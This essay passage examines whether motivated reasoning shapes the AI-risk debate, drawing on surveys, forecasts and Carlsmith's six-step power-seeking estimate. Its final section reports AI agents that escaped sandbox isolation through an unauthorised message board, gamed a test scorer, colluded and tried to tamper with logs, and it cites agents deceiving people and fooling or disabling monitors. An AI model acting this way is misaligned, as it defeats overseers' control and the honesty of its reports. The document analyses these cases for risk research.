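The definition of catastrophe may also have widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. AI could take control of the world and leave many people alive without meeting this definition. One commenter who shared the concerned group's general outlook thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes overall.

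### Priors, long arguments and track records

The sceptics accepted a 30% chance that AI will do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, which would be odd if they had been rejecting the arguments because they disliked the conclusion. Several also said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was far too high. Differing priors explain both of the sceptics' answers more simply, because people who think the world changes slowly will expect the same disasters to come later. But I don't think the data rule out the possibility that the sceptics found a disaster in the year 2600 easier to contemplate than one that would kill their children.

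The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group gave them some weight, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The sceptics' approach is defensible as a general policy, because small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. They would be judging by the conclusion only if they relaxed the policy for reassuring arguments of the same length. The institute didn't test this, though it would like to know whether the same people would disagree about long arguments on other subjects.

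In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions, then compared optimists with pessimists. They found 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk with contradictory conclusions, and used the models to trace each dispute back to the premises where it began. On average, about 40% of these premises were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values.

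Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the risk is overstated, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

This fits what the Forecasting Research Institute found, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking. Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public and made no claims about why they gave them. If Kunda is right that people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, then a person who wants AI to be safe will say that AI will develop gradually, and is unlikely to say that they hope so. A podcast guest with no preference either way could give the same reason.

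Track records might show which side judges arguments better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores an earlier and larger tournament from 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI and other threats. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

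The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, so the sceptics did not do as badly overall as this suggests. People's accuracy was not significantly related to their estimates of existential risk. Most of the collaboration's sceptics also expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress contradicts their timing more than their reasons for thinking humanity would survive. They gave their estimates in spring 2023, and some may well have changed their minds since.

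### Does anyone reject the risk because they dislike it?

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* comes closest to asking people directly. The researchers showed Americans the sentence about making extinction risk a global priority, asked whether they agreed, and had them explain why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme. One person could mention several:

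| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection is to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who made it said they still thought AI was dangerous. Those who replied that AI won't cause extinction were mostly just saying that they disbelieved the claim. They were entitled to, since the statement contains no argument for them to misjudge.

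Several of the other answers leave out a premise. "AI isn't a threat yet" is a reason not to worry now only if people will have enough time to prepare once it becomes one. Some answers also seem to rest on factual mistakes, such as the idea that an AI system can do only what it was programmed to do. Better information might change those people's minds, which would support the unfamiliarity explanation for the public, though it doesn't work for the institute's sceptics.

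Only the answers about benefits sound much like dislike. One person wrote, "I don't like the fearful/pessimistic approach," but others who mentioned benefits made a different point, for instance that AI could help humanity survive. However, people who reject a claim because it upsets them are unlikely to write that down, and may not know that it's the reason. The students at Plymouth also gave reasons for their answers that probably weren't the whole cause. So the low numbers for dislike in this table are poor evidence that dislike is rare.

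Field's survey found a closer link between wishes and beliefs. Experts who wanted AI that outperforms human scientists to arrive soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Those who never wanted anyone to build it averaged 1.8. The first group may have believed this because they wanted the technology, but believing it also gives people less reason to fear the technology and so more reason to want it. The same problem arises with the death penalty, where belief and desire usually go together.

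A randomised experiment could separate them, but the largest ones on AI risk had a different purpose. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from present harms, which concerned them much more than catastrophe anyway. A headline about catastrophe is less welcome than one about benefits, but it also makes a different claim, so a difference in responses wouldn't show that people were judging by what they wanted to be true.

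People in Michael Thaler's experiments resisted news that was bad for their political side, but not bad news that everyone dislikes equally. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so if AI risk works the same way, most of the public may have no special motive to reject the conclusion that AI could cause extinction. The motive would be stronger for a researcher who expects that conclusion to lead to limits on their own work, or an investor whose money depends on AI companies. Someone who has spent years warning about extinction could have the opposite motive, because a good argument that AI is safe would embarrass them. None of these studies measured what participants stood to lose by changing their minds.

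## How do these errors appear in the published debate about AI risk?

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk sometimes reject an argument because of its conclusion, or treat one refuted argument as proof of the opposite view. The clearest cases come from online comments. In longer work, writers more often avoid both mistakes by saying exactly which argument they are criticising. Nobody seems to have counted how often each side makes these mistakes, so the examples can't show which side reasons better.

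### Rejecting an argument because of where it leads

One commenter on a forum post about why people dismiss AI risk admitted that they used to dismiss it because the conclusion sounded silly, even though they found the arguments for AI doom fairly convincing and had no coherent reply. They would fall back on a comparison with people in the 1800s who thought electricity would raise the dead. Failed predictions about new technology are a fair reason to start with a low prior, but they don't show a mistake in any particular argument.

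*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a remark that is harder to classify. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", which is a judgment about the conclusion. But she also said she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This denies a specific premise, which people who disagree with her can dispute.

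Few people write that they reject an argument because they dislike the regulation it might lead to. One expert in Field's survey came close, answering a warning about AI by complaining about American restrictions. But people can oppose a regulation without making this mistake. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, he said it could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller models. Both objections are compatible with believing that the risk was real.

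Other critics object to the effects of talking about extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk encourages an international race to build AI, lets technology executives dominate the discussion, and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find little evidence for it. They point out, for example, that American politicians acted on deepfakes and biased AI while worry about extinction was growing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention to present harms might have grown even more without that worry. The experiments in which headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people are better evidence.

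Even if the Distraction Argument is sound, its conclusion is only about the effects of discussing the risk. A critic who then says the risk isn't real is treating an unwelcome consequence as evidence, like the Republicans who doubted a climate forecast when the proposed remedy was regulation.

People who worry about complacency can be just as unfair to reassuring claims. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. One online critic, who evidently thought this far too low, objected that Carlsmith saw only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that pursues goals. Somebody else pointed out that this was false. The 80% was Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that there would be strong incentives to build AI with three demanding properties, and he allowed that people might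 build it without such incentives. It isn't clear why the critic misread him, but someone who thinks a low estimate is dangerous has little motive to check an objection to it.

Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly if superintelligent AI is an existential threat. This is a good reason to take precautions even if the risk is small, just as a 2% chance that a bridge will collapse is a reason to inspect it. But having only one chance doesn't make the risk any larger, so it can't show that a reassuring argument is flawed. Swoboda and colleagues use the point properly, against a claim about how much effort the problem deserves.

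### What remains after a refutation

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) criticised several arguments for risk without concluding that AI is safe. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so that leaving a single thing out of an AI's values could ruin the future. An AI that lacked our dislike of boredom, for instance, might repeat one perfect moment forever.

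Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn from many photographs rarely leave out the nose. People who wrote down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned those values from many examples would more likely get everything slightly wrong. Grace doubts that such small errors would be catastrophic.

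If Grace is right, readers have one less reason to expect disaster, but others remain. One that she mentions herself is that an AI system might pretend to share its trainers' values until it was free to act on its own values, which could be almost anything. Someone who concluded that AI must be safe because human values aren't fragile would commit the argument from fallacy. Grace avoids this by saying that a gap in the case for risk "is not necessarily unfillable", and that she might even expect somebody to fill it.

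Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point seven weeks later in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. If all their answers were correct, the case for risk would be only as strong as it was before Grace criticised it.

*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five challenges to theorems that are supposed to support the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. A reader could accept all five and still worry about AI for reasons that don't depend on the theorems.

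Carlsmith is just as careful with an argument for his own side. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so we should be wary of building machines more intelligent than us. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. He is still worried about building such machines, but for other reasons.

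People defending the case for risk can show the same restraint. Steven Pinker wrote that we can deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer by not building one. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could copy itself to other computers and anticipate attempts to switch it off. They also doubt that companies would agree to stop before building such a system, since no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023.

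If these replies succeed, they remove one reason to think that people would stop a hostile superintelligence. They don't show that anyone will build one or that it would be hostile, because the objection assumed both for the sake of argument. The reply about switching it off also assumes a system far better than people at almost everything. People might still notice and stop a weaker one.

Swoboda and colleagues examined three objections and concluded that none was a compelling reason to pay less attention to the risk from AI. They don't claim to have proved that AI is dangerous. They say that other objections exist, and that critics may hold subtler versions of these three.

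### Accusations of motive

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, published a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's views. One commenter found the critique hard to read in good faith because the company's business depends on faster AI progress. Another commenter replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced the risk was very low.

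People defended both sides in similar ways. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, said he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky said he had already changed the institute's mission twice and had received a separate gift partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. Others pointed out that Soares could earn more in the software industry.

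These replies may show that everyone involved is sincere, but neither they nor the accusations show whose arguments are right. In 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for assuming that people are wrong and then explaining why they believe what they do. His example was a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. You can only find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking his sums. If they are wrong, his wishes may explain why he made the mistake.

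People can also easily invent a motive for either position. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk, sees it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues answer that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company could have both motives, since a frightening product sounds powerful but may also attract regulation. If the desire for profit could lead a company either to exaggerate or to minimise the risk, that desire is weak evidence about whether the risk is real.

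Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. If an AI company publishes the results of its own safety tests, outsiders usually can't repeat the tests, so they should ask whether the company would have published bad results. The reader who suspected that a pill's manufacturer had run the trial was right to discount the trial for the same reason. When readers can check an argument's steps themselves, a suspicious motive is only a reason to check carefully and to look for evidence the author may have left out.

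Barnett thinks the people around us influence our opinions far more than money does. Carlsmith says he most often discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it, and he expects this to distort his judgment in ways that are hard to correct. Someone whose friends all work on making AI more powerful could say something similar. Carlsmith's admission is a reason to put less trust in his estimates, but readers still have to work out which of them are wrong.

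### Do small biases add up?

One researcher who studied the neuroscience of motivated reasoning now works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that small biases compound in this field. The questions are complicated and clear feedback is rare, so people have to use their judgment at many stages. They frame a question, choose which evidence to look at, judge how good it is, and later recall parts of it. They also rely on people they trust, who have been through the same stages. If the biases all favour one conclusion, their effects multiply.

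He put rough numbers on this by treating each bias as a factor that multiplies a person's odds. For a typical thinker, they are:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These factors multiply to about 9. He lowers this to 6.6 because the biases won't all push in the same direction. Someone whose evidence justified 50% confidence would then be about 87% confident. He estimates 58% for a person who works very hard to avoid bias.

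These are guesses and extrapolations from laboratory studies, as he stresses. Most of the studies gave students or online volunteers fairly simple tasks, and nobody has measured the total bias of people who work on alignment. He found no usable data on the effect of framing, and he mostly assumed that social influences were about as large as people's own biases.

Turning the laboratory results into factors is also doubtful. The factor of 1.9 comes from studies in which people chose nearly twice as many articles that supported their views as opposed them. The effect on their beliefs depends on how persuasive the articles are and whether people take into account that they chose them. The factor of 1.12 comes from ratings of evidence, but people who give an unwelcome argument a low rating may still change their minds almost as much as others do.

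His general point, that several small biases in the same direction add up to a larger one, doesn't depend on these numbers. But it doesn't show who is biased in which direction. He suggests that some people may be attached to a bright future and others to seeing themselves as willing to face doom, so neither side can use his estimate to discount only the other's confidence.

### Six probabilities that multiply to 5%

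Carlsmith's estimate is unusually easy to check for such biases, because he divided it into six steps and gave a probability for each. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do by gaining power over people. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true:

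| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
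| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who finds 5% too high has to say which probability they would lower. Suppose they think the right figure is 0.1%, close to what the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. They could keep five of Carlsmith's estimates and reduce step 5 from 40% to 0.8%, or they could roughly halve all six. Either way, they need reasons to doubt specific steps, for example that governments would shut down dangerous systems long before people lost control, rather than just the view that extinction sounds absurd.

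A reader who finds 5% too low has the same task, but would have to change more steps. Even if they were certain of steps 3, 4 and 5, the total would be only 49%. To get above 50%, they would also have to raise the probability of another step or think that AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He gave the new total in a note added to his report but didn't say which steps had changed. He could have doubled the total by raising step 3 from 40% to 80%, or by raising steps 3 and 5 to about 57% each. These changes would mean different things, since step 3 is about how hard the technical problem is and step 5 is about whether people could contain the damage.

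Soares did say where he disagreed. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own probabilities for a shorter version of the argument:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
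| Unsafe ones in use then cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| **Total** | **about 5%** | **77%** | **17** |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree least about when people will be able to build the technology and most about what would happen once unsafe systems were in use. Soares doubts that society would respond competently, even after some serious warnings. Superforecasters who reviewed the six-step version of Carlsmith's argument also differed from him most about the later stages, but they were more optimistic than he was. They gave step 5 a probability of 5%, compared with his 40%, and put the whole argument at 1%. All of them could therefore learn more by discussing how well people would contain dangerous AI than by comparing their overall probabilities.

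Soares also thinks that dividing the argument into stages tends to make the final probability too low. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and even six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith mentions the problem and tried to guard against it by checking his estimate with fewer steps. But he also points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that a short argument can hide them. Anyone who thinks he made this mistake should still say which of his probabilities is too low.

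The table also shows how much a consistent bias could matter. Lowering each of the six estimates by a tenth of its value would give 2.7%, and raising each by a tenth, up to a maximum of 100%, would give 8.7%. A small bias at every step could therefore explain why one careful person says 3% and another says 9%, but not why one says 0.1% and another 77%.

Refuting a step in Carlsmith's argument wouldn't prove that AI is safe. He notes that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and that systems without all three properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two to his total for such possibilities. But he says he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the steps was false.

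### Checking the steps against events

Researchers can already test parts of this argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Events can also provide evidence. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. In August, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, published a report on the agents' behaviour.

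In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and his fellow investigators found. About 1,200 agents were in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them, but over seven days they used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in a test of hacking ability. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, at least one agent refused to take part and called another's actions malicious.

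Anyone who doubted Carlsmith's argument because they thought AI systems couldn't coordinate over several days, or wouldn't break rules unless a person told them to, should now doubt it less. The incident is most relevant to step 1, which requires systems that can plan, and step 3, which requires that safe systems be much harder to build.

How much an incident should change the total depends on how surprising the incident would have been if the technical problem were fairly easy. Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 and thinks the incident is twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build. Step 3 then rises to 57%, and the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3% if nothing else changes. A reader who thinks the incident was equally likely either way should leave step 3 at 40%.

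The incident doesn't establish the later steps. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and the investigators' summary doesn't describe an attempt to gain lasting power. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits on hard tasks, but that METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The report predates the July incident and so can't settle how to interpret it. But step 4 requires over a trillion dollars of damage, and step 5 requires people to lose power permanently. After the attack on Hugging Face, people could still investigate and respond.

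Carlsmith gave step 4 only 65% partly because he expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings. If developers fix the causes of the July attack, it could become evidence that people can correct such problems, but if similar attacks continue after the supposed fixes, steps 4 and 5 become more plausible. METR found in June that monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and agents could fool or disable some of them.

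The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. A LessWrong commenter complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access while taking credit for an independent investigation.

METR has since asked AI companies to record such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants to know what drove the behaviour and how training led to it. The answers would help people judge step 3. The incident is weak evidence that safe systems are much harder to build if the agents cheated because of a training flaw that developers can easily correct, but the evidence is stronger if agents keep cheating after developers have tried several remedies.
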